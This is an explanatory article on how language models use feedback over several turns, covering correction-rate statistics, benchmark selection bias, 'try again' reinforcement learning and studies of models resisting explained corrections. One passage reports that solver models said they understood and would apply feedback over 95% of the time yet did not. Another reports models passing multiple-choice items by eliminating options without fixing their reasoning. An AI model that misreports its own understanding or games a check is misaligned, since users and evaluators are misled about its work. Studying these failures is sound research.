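Testers usually count a problem as failed after a single sample, so some failures are just bad luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems and no chance of solving another 100. On its first attempt, it solves about 50 of the 200. If it then retries the 150 it failed, it will solve about 25 of them, or 17%, without any feedback.

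Now suppose training makes the model solve 80 of the coin-flip problems every time and changes nothing else. It gets about 90 problems right at first, and only 10 of its 110 failures are on the remaining coin-flip problems. A fresh attempt fixes about 5 of the failures, or 4.5%. The apparent correction rate has dropped by almost three quarters because the model became more consistent.

Subtracting the success rate on retries without feedback removes these lucky corrections on average. But if a model would solve a problem on half of those retries, feedback can raise its success rate on that problem by at most 50 percentage points. Feedback therefore has less room to help when many of the failures were unlucky. Choosing problems that both models failed once doesn't prevent this, because either model may have been unlucky.

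A better method uses one set of samples to choose the problems and another to measure the models. For example, a tester could draw 16 first answers per problem from each model and choose the problems that neither model solved in its first eight. A model that solves a problem half the time has only a 1 in 256 chance of failing it eight times in a row. For a problem it solves one time in ten, the chance is 43%, so some of these problems will be chosen. The measured success rate on them is zero in the first eight samples, but the second eight give an unbiased estimate of the success rate of a fresh attempt. The tester can also take the wrong answers for the feedback test from the second set.

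Published benchmarks often choose problems based on the same model answers they later score. In an extreme case, *Self-Correction Bench* includes a set of errors that models had made and left uncorrected, so, as the paper acknowledges, the models' score for correcting those errors in their own answers is 0% by construction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed problems that GPT-3.5 had solved within two turns from MINT, their benchmark for conversations with tools and feedback. They then reported that GPT-3.5 improved faster with extra turns than any other model whose rate they measured. This ranking isn't a fair comparison because the filter had removed GPT-3.5's quickest successes.

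### When a weaker start pays off

Developers choosing between two models care about the final answer as well as responsiveness. If a model fixes a constant share c of its remaining failures at each turn, a share 1 − c survives each time. After k feedback turns,

Aₖ = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)ᵏ

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this for the case where a perfect checker protects every right answer. Here is what it gives for a model with a better first answer and a model with a better correction rate:

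| Feedback turns | a = 0.6, c = 0.1 | a = 0.3, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 77.9% |

The weaker starter overtakes at the fourth feedback turn. For any such pair, the curves cross at

k = ln[(1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁)] / ln[(1 − c₁)/(1 − c₂)]

where model 1 is the better starter. The result here is 3.07, so the fourth turn is the first whole turn after the crossing. It is sensitive to the correction rates. If the weaker starter fixed 15% of failures per turn instead of 25%, it would not overtake until the tenth turn.

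Real curves flatten sooner than the formula predicts, mainly because models correct the easier failures first. In the 200-problem example, if the base model kept correcting 40% of its remaining failures each turn and the trained model 30%, the base model would overtake at the fourth turn, with 90.9% against 90.4%. But the base model's 40% is an average of 51% on the problems that the trained model had solved and 29% on the shared failures. If those separate rates stay constant instead, the base model reaches only 88.9% after four turns, and the trained model is still ahead with 90.2%.

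Models also have almost no chance of correcting some failures, perhaps because they lack the knowledge or the feedback is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that progress slowed after two to four rounds. Without a perfect checker, models also change some right answers to wrong ones. If a model keeps a share h of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones each turn, the 2025 theory predicts that its accuracy will settle at c/(1 − h + c). Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% of its right answers to school maths problems and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, which gives a limit of 84%. Yang and colleagues report that predictions from one round closely matched the results of five real rounds for eight models, but these models revised without outside feedback and saw only their latest answer.

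The first thing to check when choosing a model is how many feedback turns users will give. In the table's example, the better starter does better whenever users give up within three feedback turns. The harm from a wrong first answer matters too. The weaker starter gives 70 wrong first answers per 100 problems and the better starter gives 40, which could rule out the weaker starter if people act on the first answer, as they might with a question about a drug dose. This gap matters much less for code that has to pass tests before anyone uses it.

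The weaker starter also needs more feedback, about 191 messages per 100 problems over four turns, compared with 138 for the better starter. That is about 13 extra messages for each additional problem solved. Automatic tests can provide these messages almost for free, but Wang and colleagues estimated that a message from a person takes 96 seconds and costs 90 cents, so each additional solution would cost about $12. Leaving some wrong answers without feedback also lowers the weaker starter's results more. It solves more problems than the better starter after four turns only if at least 88% of the failed problems get feedback for as long as they need it.

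The most direct way to choose a model is to test the candidates with the kind of feedback they will get in use. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who used ten coding tasks from HumanEval Pro to choose among four models. The model with the best score over five independent attempts later solved 70.8% of new tasks within five attempts with feedback. Choosing by the score over three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8%, and the selection test cost less. The set had only 40 tasks, and the feedback gave details of failed tests, which is more than many users provide.

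### Studies that report both scores

Wang and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 2 70B and the chat version, which was trained with RLHF. With one turn, the base model solved 1.9% of problems and the chat model 4.3%. With two turns, the base model led by 19.4% to 14.3%, and with five, by 26.4% to 17.9%. This looks like the crossover in the formula, but the chat model may mainly have been worse at using Python, which the models could run in the extra turns. The only feedback was a single message saying that an answer was wrong.

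The researchers then added feedback with explanations from GPT-4, keeping the five-turn limit. The base model gained 8.9 points and the chat model 8.7, or 12% and 11% of the problems each had left unsolved. At this size, RLHF and the other chat training had little effect on the overall benefit from explanations. Among the smaller models, the base version gained more than the chat version (8.7 versus 5.6 points at 13B, and 4.9 versus 1.7 at 7B), although the 7B chat model sometimes failed to produce readable output.

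The average for the 70B pair also hides a reversal on household decision-making tasks, where the chat model gained 20.1 points and the base model gained 14.2. The chat model had far more failures left to fix, and the base model's gain was larger as a share of its remaining failures (35% versus 26%).

Mishra and colleagues also tracked their fine-tuned coding model through several rounds of reinforcement learning. Its first-answer accuracy rose from 36.5% to 43.3%, and its correction rate rose from 10 of 66 failures (15%) to 16 of 59 (27%). Both tests used the same type of prompt. The RL was single-turn, but seven of the eight prompts in the last round asked the model to repair faulty code. First-answer accuracy and correction rate can therefore improve together when the training prompts contain feedback. The evidence is weak, because the model made only six more corrections on a set of 26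 tasks.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), training improved only the first answer. Over three stages, first-answer accuracy on chemical reactions rose from 28.7% to 38.9% and then 41.6%. When told their answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the models fixed only about 6% of their wrong answers and abandoned 22–32% of their right ones. A neutral request to review the answer changed accuracy by less than one point at every stage, so most of the loss in accuracy came from telling the models they were wrong.

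Raw gains are easier to compare when models start from the same accuracy. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B in three ways that improved its first answers to olympiad maths problems by about the same amount. Only the version trained on conversations with a teacher kept extending its lead over the original model as the feedback continued. The versions trained with single-turn RL or on written solutions did not, but this doesn't mean they had become less responsive to feedback. A model with better first answers has fewer mistakes left to correct, so it has to correct a larger share of them just to keep the same lead in percentage points.

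## Testing whether the model changes a wrong answer when told to try again

The least a user can say about a wrong answer is that it is wrong. A bare verdict like this doesn't explain the mistake, but it does rule out one answer, so repeating that answer can't help. The test therefore needs no teacher model:

1. Ask a question with a checkable answer.
2. If the model gets it wrong, reply "Incorrect. Please try again."
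3. Continue until the model is right or has answered five times.
4. Count the different answers it gave.
5. Do the same with the starting model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran this test in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (July 2025). Their distinct-answer ratio is the share of a model's answers that it hadn't already given in the conversation.

### Distinct answers before and after training

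They compared published models with the models that developers had trained them from. The developers had used four reinforcement learning algorithms, which differ mainly in how they turn rewards into weight updates. The ratio fell in every pair, including these four:

| Algorithm | Starting model | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.0% | 15.4% |
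| GRPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.6% | 51.7% |

All four starting models are base models, and the trained models had no separate instruction tuning that could explain the drop. But the prompt used a chat format and asked for reasoning and answers inside special tags, which base models often handle badly, so some of their "distinct" answers may have been formatting errors. All the models also belong to the Qwen family, which has responded unusually to reinforcement learning in other experiments.

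The paper illustrates the change with a puzzle. Each letter of the alphabet has a value between −2 and 2, following a repeating pattern with one unknown value, X, and the letters of "numeric" add up to −1. Before reinforcement learning (RL), the model answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. After single-turn RL, it answered 2 all five times, with almost the same reasoning each time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues write that the earlier model never reached the solution, but its fourth answer was right. The other six letters of "numeric" add up to −2, so X is 1. The checker probably rejected the answer because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of "1". Still, the model never calculated X in its reasoning, and it may have been guessing, since X had only five possible values.

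### What goes into the ratio

The paper doesn't say whether the ratio includes problems that a model solved. This could change the result completely. Suppose a base model solves 20% of problems at once and a trained model solves 60%. Neither solves any more after feedback, and both give three distinct answers in five attempts at each remaining problem. The ratio then depends on the method of calculation:

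| Calculation | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems only | 60% | 60% |
| All problems, distinct answers ÷ answers given | 68% | 84% |
| All problems, distinct answers ÷ 5 | 52% | 36% |

The last method shows a large drop even though the models respond to feedback in the same way. None of the three methods can produce the 15.4% reported for Dr. GRPO, because a model that answers at all gives at least one distinct answer in five, or 20%. The researchers may have allowed more turns, or left out answers they couldn't read. Without the exact calculation, it's hard to tell how much of the drop in the published pairs comes from better first answers.

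A second result avoids this issue because it covers only failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with single-turn PPO on competition maths problems. On nearly 70% of the problems that the trained model failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time. They don't report this figure for the model before training, so we can't tell how much of the repetition the training caused.

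The 70% also overstates how often the model repeats itself after a first mistake. Suppose the model gets 100 problems wrong at first, never changes its answer on 40, and tries new answers on the other 60, solving 43 of them. Of the 57 problems still unsolved, 40 (70%) have five identical answers, but the model repeated itself on only 40% of the problems it first got wrong. A better test would also count the problems it later solved.

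### Why a confident model repeats itself

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the repetition with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent samples from a model are the same. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, both samples are y with probability q(y)². Adding this up over all answers gives

collision probability = Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H)

Here H = −Σ q(y) log q(y) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The inequality holds because Σ q(y)² is the average of q(y) over answers drawn from the model, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is −H. For a model choosing between two answers, this gives:

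| Probabilities | Lower bound, exp(−H) | Collision probability | Chance of five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 59% |

If training concentrates probability on one answer, independent samples will repeat that answer more often. A model that gave its most likely answer 93% of the time, regardless of feedback, would give that answer five times in a row about 70% of the time.

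There is good evidence that this kind of training narrows a model's answers. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 maths problems whose answers were checked automatically. First-answer accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 training steps, the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in 256 independent attempts fell below the base model's. They found that the training mostly reinforced solutions the base model already favoured, and made correct solutions to some other problems less likely. Because the attempts were independent, the experiment doesn't measure how the models respond to being told they are wrong.

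The collision argument also doesn't show whether a model changes a wrong answer when told to try again. Its proof assumes that the model ignores feedback and draws every answer from the same distribution, then shows that such a model repeats itself. But a model can give the same first answer almost every time and still rule it out once it has failed. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. It has a 41% chance of being right within five attempts if it ignores its failures, but is certain to be right by the second if it rules out the failed answer.

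Real models usually fall between these extremes. If the verdict divides the odds of repeating the failed answer by 9, a model that started at 50% repeats it 10% of the time, and a model that started at 90% repeats it 50% of the time. A drop in the distinct-answer ratio could therefore come entirely from a stronger prior.

Models also repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to low entropy. In *Feedback That Backfires*, for example, they copy failed tool calls. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes roughly 70–90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to mistakes carried over from the model's own earlier responses. A model could therefore give fairly varied answers to a fresh question and still copy its own previous answer when told to try again.

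To separate these causes, a tester can measure how often the model gives a particular wrong answer when it first sees the question, after a neutral request to try again, and after a message saying the answer is wrong. The first rate reflects the prior, the change from the first to the second includes any copying, and the change from the second to the third shows the effect of the verdict. As before, the comparison should use odds. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) describes two similar controls, one that removes only the feedback and one that removes only the model's previous response.

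### Rewarding the model for trying something else

Liu, Wang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which they call Unary Feedback as Observation, or UFO. "Unary" means that the model only ever receives one kind of feedback, a message that it was wrong. The method turns an ordinary set of questions and answers into conversations:

1. The model answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a program adds it to the prompt with a message such as "try again", and the model answers once more. This continues for up to five attempts in the main version.
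3. A right answer ends the conversation and earns a reward that shrinks with each extra attempt. With a decay factor of 0.5, a right answer earns 1 on the first attempt, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third.
4. The program subtracts a repetition penalty, λ · (1 − E/T), where E is the number of distinct answers, T is the number of attempts and λ sets the size of the penalty.
5. PPO updates the model to make high-reward conversations more likely.

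This method rewards the model for recovering from a wrong answer, which single-turn RL does not. The reward decay keeps the model from wasting early attempts, and it cut the average number of attempts by roughly 10% without lowering the success rate. The penalty for repeated answers applies even when the model never finds the solution. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4 for five identical wrong answers and zero for five different ones.

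On held-out maths problems, the UFO model's success rate was up to 14% higher than that of the model trained with single-turn RL. But the UFO model had five attempts in one conversation, while the single-turn model had five independent attempts and was not told when one failed. When the researchers gave both models five turns with feedback, which gives a fairer estimate of what the training added, UFO's best result was a little over 6% higher in relative terms.

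The message itself also seems to matter. Peak performance was over 8% higher with "try again" in both training and testing than with a blank message. Different wordings worked about equally well. During UFO training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%. The repetition penalty directly rewards distinct answers, so the increase shows that the penalty worked but isn't independent evidence that the model understands feedback better.

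### A study that found little benefit

In October 2025, Liu, Song and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They argued that a maths question already contains everything needed to solve it. A failed attempt adds little beyond ruling out one answer, so the model can start again without special training.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using GRPO for five passes through the data. One version had single-turn training. The others could try again after a message that their answer was wrong or badly formatted, and had one of three training schemes:

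| Scheme | Responses that training updates | Reward for eventually being right |
|---|---|---|
| UACR | All | 1 |
| ULCR | Only the last | 1 |
| UADR | All | 1/log₂(t + 1) on attempt t |

The third scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer on the first attempt, 0.63 on the second and 0.32 on the eighth. None of the schemes penalises repetition.

The researchers tested every version on 1,319 problems, both with up to eight turns of conversation and with eight independent attempts (Pass@8). With eight turns, single-turn and multi-turn training gave similar accuracy. With independent attempts, the multi-turn models did clearly worse under the first two schemes, but the gap was much smaller under the third. Chance differences between runs were probably small, since repeated single-turn runs differed by about two problems on average.

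However, these tests used temperature 0, so the eight independent attempts are nearly identical and Pass@8 is close to first-answer accuracy. The single-turn model scored about the same on Pass@8 as it did with eight turns, so seven rounds of feedback corrected very few of its mistakes. Under the first two schemes, the multi-turn models started with lower accuracy than the single-turn model but finished with about the same, so they must have corrected more mistakes.

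On this reading, the study doesn't contradict the finding that single-turn models repeat themselves, because it doesn't count distinct answers. It gives a good reason to prefer single-turn training for problems like these, since users get a better first answer and do no worse by the eighth.

The two studies also differ in ways that could explain why only one found a higher final score from multi-turn training:

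- **Room to improve.** GSM8K is easy for these models. In the results of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a 3B Qwen model with single-turn RL on other maths problems reached 93.0% on GSM8K, and the UFO version reached 95.3%. On problems like those in training, the scores were 79.7% and 88.5%.
- **Practice at recovering.** A model that solves most training problems at once rarely sees a second turn, so multi-turn training on an easy dataset has less to teach it.
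- **Rewards.** UFO combines reward decay with a repetition penalty. Two of the three schemes in the later study had neither, and the third had only the decay.
- **Training.** The studies used different algorithms, datasets and numbers of turns.

A run of both methods on the same hard problems, with and without the repetition penalty, would show which of these matters most.

### New answers that are only guesses

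Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, ran part of this comparison. They trained two instruction-tuned models on competition maths with single-turn PPO or UFO, then gave every version up to five attempts in a conversation. These are average success rates on three maths benchmarks and three multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model and training | Maths | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, starting model | 34.8% | 57.9% |
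| Qwen2.5 3B, single-turn PPO | 44.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, UFO | 48.5% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 32.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-turn PPO | 37.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UFO | 39.9% | 72.3% |

Mu and colleagues report that the Qwen model trained with single-turn PPO was "almost unable to continue correcting its answers", which supports the original finding. The Llama results show that UFO's advantage over single-turn training isn't limited to Qwen. All the training was on maths, but the advantage is only 2 to 4 points on maths, compared with 7 to 14 on multiple choice.

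Elimination may explain much of this difference. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, picking one option at random and repeating it succeeds 25% of the time. Five random guesses, with repeats allowed, succeed 76% of the time, and crossing out each failed option guarantees success by the fourth attempt. The Qwen model scored 45.1% after single-turn PPO and 71.2% after UFO, so even the better version did worse over five attempts than random guessing would. Mu and colleagues noticed models guessing by elimination, especially Llama. Elimination uses the feedback, but it doesn't much help a user who wanted the model to find its mistake.

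They tested their own training method, DRIFT, which uses the same repetition penalty as UFO, with and without the penalty on 500 maths problems. With the penalty, the model gave an average of 2.04 distinct answers to each problem it never solved, up from 1.76 without it. Accuracy after five attempts rose from 55.8% to 58.2%. This gain doesn't appear to come from trying new answers, because first-answer accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 36.0% to 38.6%, and the number of corrected mistakes hardly changed, at 98 with the penalty and 99 without it.

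A tester can check for this by comparing the correction rate with what elimination alone would achieve. Suppose fresh attempts at a problem give the right answer 10% of the time, the original wrong answer 60% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. A model that only crosses out its failed answer will be right 10 times out of 40, or 25%. In general, elimination gives

p / (1 − f)

where p is the chance that a fresh attempt is right and f is the chance that it repeats the failed answer. A higher correction rate suggests that the verdict led the model to reconsider the problem. A lower one means that the model kept repeating itself, or moved to answers worse than its usual alternatives. Multiple-choice questions are a poor choice for this test because there are so few alternatives to rule out.

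### Newer models

Yen and colleagues tested newer models on two sets of Python tasks in October 2026. Each model had either five independent attempts or five attempts in sequence, with a message after each failure saying only that the code had failed hidden tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | MBPP Pro, independent | MBPP Pro, verdict | HumanEval Pro, independent | HumanEval Pro, verdict |
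|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 35.8% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Sonnet gained 17 and 26 points when told that its code had failed, probably because it could work out what had gone wrong. All of these models had finished their post-training, so a model can still make use of being told only that its answer was wrong, even after extensive post-training.

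Repetition explains only some of the differences between models. Qwen submitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek did so in 6%, while Sonnet and Gemini never did. These figures probably come from runs where the models also saw details of the failed tests. DeepSeek almost always changed its code, but the verdict helped it little more than it helped Qwen. Counting identical submissions also misses some repetition, because different code can contain the same mistake.

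The verdict was much less useful on tasks where an answer had to meet a long list of requirements. Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, later attempts fixed 34.4% of the requirements that the first attempt had missed. Independent attempts fixed 36.5%, and the difference was well within the margin of error. When later attempts followed feedback from a critic with access to the requirements, they fixed 73.8%. A model that gains nothing from "try again" may therefore still respond well to feedback that explains what to correct.

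The experiment doesn't include matching versions of these newer models from before reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether training made any of them more or less responsive. The largest model that these studies compare before and after training is still the 32B model trained with DAPO, whose distinct-answer ratio fell by about 12 points. Repeating that comparison with stored wrong answers and counting successful corrections would show whether the model had become less responsive or only more confident.

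## Testing whether the model uses explained corrections

An explained correction identifies the wrong step or the missing requirement without giving the answer. A model that repeats its answer after "try again" may lack a way to improve it, but an accurate explanation should provide one. The first researchers to test this kind of feedback on models with and without post-training concluded that the training usually hurt performance.

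### Early evidence that training hurts

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used their MINT benchmark to measure how much feedback helps models with reasoning, programming and household decision-making. Each model attempted 586 tasks twice, with the same limits on the number of turns and solutions, and GPT-4 commented on the model's work only the second time. The gain from feedback is the second success rate minus the first.

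GPT-4's comments were a reasonable substitute for human feedback. Human judges rated 91% of them at least as helpful as comments written by people, and GPT-3.5 solved about a third of tasks whether the comments came from GPT-4 or from people.

This table gives the gains for every trained model whose base model was also in the study. The last two columns show each gain divided by the share of tasks the model did not solve without comments.

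| Base model | Trained version | Gain, base | Gain, trained | Share of unsolved, base | Share of unsolved, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA 7B | Instruction-tuned | 11.9 | 17.2 | 12% | 19% |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | Instruction-tuned | 13.5 | 7.8 | 17% | 9% |
| CodeLLaMA 34B | Instruction-tuned | 14.5 | 10.2 | 20% | 12% |
| Lemur 70B | Instruction-tuned | 7.5 | 6.7 | 10% | 11% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Vicuna (instruction-tuned) | 4.9 | 9.0 | 5% | 10% |
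| LLaMA 2 13B | Vicuna (instruction-tuned) | 8.7 | 2.1 | 10% | 2% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Chat (with RLHF) | 4.9 | 1.7 | 5% | 2% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Chat (with RLHF) | 8.7 | 5.6 | 10% | 6% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Chat (with RLHF) | 8.9 | 8.7 | 12% | 11% |

The trained model gained less in seven of the nine pairs. Wang and colleagues named CodeLLaMA 7B, Vicuna 7B and Lemur as exceptions, although Lemur also gained slightly less. After training, Lemur's success rate with comments was 10 points higher. The researchers suggested that Vicuna and Lemur benefited from training on real multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT, but the 13B Vicuna did far worse than its base model.

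Formatting explains part of this pattern. The Vicuna models wrote a stray backslash before underscores, which broke their code, and at least 15% of the ChatGPT conversations contained the same error. The instruction-tuned CodeLLaMA 34B put the wrong tag around its code on every programming task and solved almost none of them, with or without comments. Leaving out the programming tasks shrinks the gap between the two 34B models from 4.3 points to about 2.4. Formatting also hurt some base models. CodeLLaMA 7B often produced unreadable output and solved no reasoning or programming tasks without comments, so its instruction-tuned version may have gained more just because it could follow the format.

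Chance could also account for some of the 4.3-point gap between the two 34B models' gains. The gap's 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points if the gains are independent and comments never turn a success into a failure. Any such reversals would make the margin wider.

MINT's only evidence on preference training comes from the three LLaMA 2 chat models, and Wang and colleagues wrote that it was hard to conclude that RLHF hurts performance in general.

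### Whether the model asks for an explanation

People often explain what they want only when asked, so a model that stops asking will receive fewer explanations, even if it uses them just as well as before.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three ways people check their understanding in conversation: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took real conversations from emotional support, teaching and persuasion, and had models write each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the same preceding dialogue. On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these.

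To find the cause, they instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and then trained it with DPO, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each checkpoint's timing matched people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on agreement. During DPO, agreement fell as training continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three moves.

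But only some of the moves became rarer. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages in the instruction-tuned model to 16% in the DPO model, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions stayed below 1%, compared with 3% for people. Models from another series, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, showed a more general decline. The moves became about 7% less frequent after PPO and 12% less frequent after DPO, and agreement with people fell by around 40% after both.

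Mistral's DPO training may explain this, because it favoured answering straight away over asking a question. In the training data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

This looks more like a change in default behaviour than a lost ability. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Its timing improved for follow-up questions but not for clarifying questions. To test whether a model asks questions separately from whether it uses the replies, a tester can give both models the same ambiguous request and count their questions. The tester can then give both the same clarification and check their answers.

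### Ten rounds of good feedback

*Feedback Friction* tests whether a model uses feedback of high quality. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues first released it in June 2025 and revised it for the NeurIPS conference that year. The test has three steps:

1. A "solver" model answers a question with a known answer.
2. If it is wrong, a second model writes feedback. This model can see the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a worked solution. A program replaces any mention of the final answer with a placeholder.
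3. The solver tries again with all its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt. This continues for up to ten rounds, and a right answer ends the process.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking). The nine tasks included AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions).

The researchers compared three grades of feedback. The lowest was only the verdict that the answer was wrong. In the middle grade, the solver explained its own mistake after seeing the correct answer. In the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation. They ran this comparison on the Llama models, and final accuracy was higher with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations than with verdicts alone:

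| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 points | +13.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 points | +10.6 points |

On AIME, that means solving eight to ten more of the 30 problems. These models can clearly use explanations, so the remaining question is how much of the explanations they fail to use.

To answer it, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared each solver with its target accuracy, the ideal score introduced earlier. For the calculation, they refer readers to their classification of the remaining errors, but they give no formula there. The most natural reading is

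target = A + (1 − A) · R

where A is accuracy after ten rounds and R is the share of remaining failures that they attribute to resistance, meaning that the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback. For example, if a model finishes at 90% and resistance accounts for 60% of its failures, its target is 96%. On this reading, the gap is simply the share of all problems that the model failed through resistance. It is only as reliable as the classification.

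Every solver levelled off below its target. Even the best models finished 15–25% below it on AIME, which is only about five to eight problems, and 3–8% below it on GPQA. No model scored above 20% on the hardest task, multiplying five-digit numbers as if they were hexadecimal.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the failures of the two Claude versions. It agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample of 50 errors per task. These are the shares that it attributed to resistance:

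| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these percentages probably describe very few questions. The 85.7% for GPQA is what six failures out of seven would give.

"Resistance" is also a broad category. A model that keeps its old answer counts, but so can one that accepts the correction and then makes another mistake, or one that lacks the skill to apply it. The label o4-mini used, "not following the feedback", doesn't separate these cases.

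Another difficulty is that a model can have good reason to keep its answer, as in one example the paper presents as resistance. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. GPT-4.1 mini replied that Scout should review the history and work out which crop had really come first, but it offered no fact against wheat, and Scout chose wheat again. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, which supports Scout's answer.

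The multiple-choice results are harder to dismiss, because a model could answer every GPQA question within four attempts by eliminating options, even if the answer key were wrong. Maverick finished at 96.5% after ten rounds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often kept choosing the same one or two options, although they were told after each attempt that it was wrong.

*Feedback Friction* tested only post-trained solvers and included no base models. It therefore shows resistance to feedback in trained models, but it can't show that training made them less responsive.

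### Possible causes of the resistance

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance and rejected most of them. A question's familiarity, measured by Wikipedia views for the people and things in it, had no consistent relationship with Llama 3.3's accuracy before or after feedback. Models were not noticeably more resistant on questions that needed more reasoning steps. The models also did not all fail the same questions. Of the problems that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed 36% on AIME and under 1% on ordinary five-digit multiplication. Presenting the feedback as a dialogue instead of a single prompt made little difference.

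The first version of the paper also rejected overconfidence as an explanation, but the revised version reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the entropy of the final answers. The solver corrected almost none of its mistakes when the answers were nearly all the same, but 40–80% of them when the answers varied.

This fits the idea that a strong prior makes an answer hard to change, but confidence may not be the cause, for two reasons. First, the samples came from prompts that already included the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after receiving a correction has already failed to use it, so the confidence measure partly captures the failure it is meant to explain. Second, varied answers give a model more chances to succeed by luck. A model that ignored all feedback but had a 10% chance of being right on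 each attempt would still solve 65% of such questions within ten retries. A better test would measure confidence before any feedback and subtract the success rate from retries without feedback.

The solvers' own reports were unreliable. When the researchers asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs, they answered yes more than 95% of the time, but then failed to make the correction.

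The researchers also tried to reduce the resistance in the two Llama 4 models. They first raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, which made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. They then had the solver generate 25 answers per round, discarded any that repeated an earlier final answer, and picked one of the rest at random. If none remained, they picked from all 25. This improved accuracy further, but the models still fell short of their targets.

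On GPQA, that remaining shortfall shows how little the models varied their answers. A readable answer could still be wrong after ten rounds only if whole batches of 25 samples contained no untried option.

### Feedback that a program can write

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt about feedback quality by using programs to check the model's drafts, since a program that counts words can't misunderstand a problem as a critic can. The tasks ask for texts that meet precise requirements, such as an exact length, certain words in certain positions, or a limit on the length of each sentence. After each draft, a program lists everything still wrong, and the model has up to eight revisions to fix it. For example, the program might report that a text has 112 words and must lose 12 to reach the required 100.

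They tested 19 models on 480 cases for each of three types of requirement. The final success rates, averaged over the three types, ranged from 17% to nearly 100%:

| Model | Exact length | Average of all three types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 69.0% |
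| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 38.1% |

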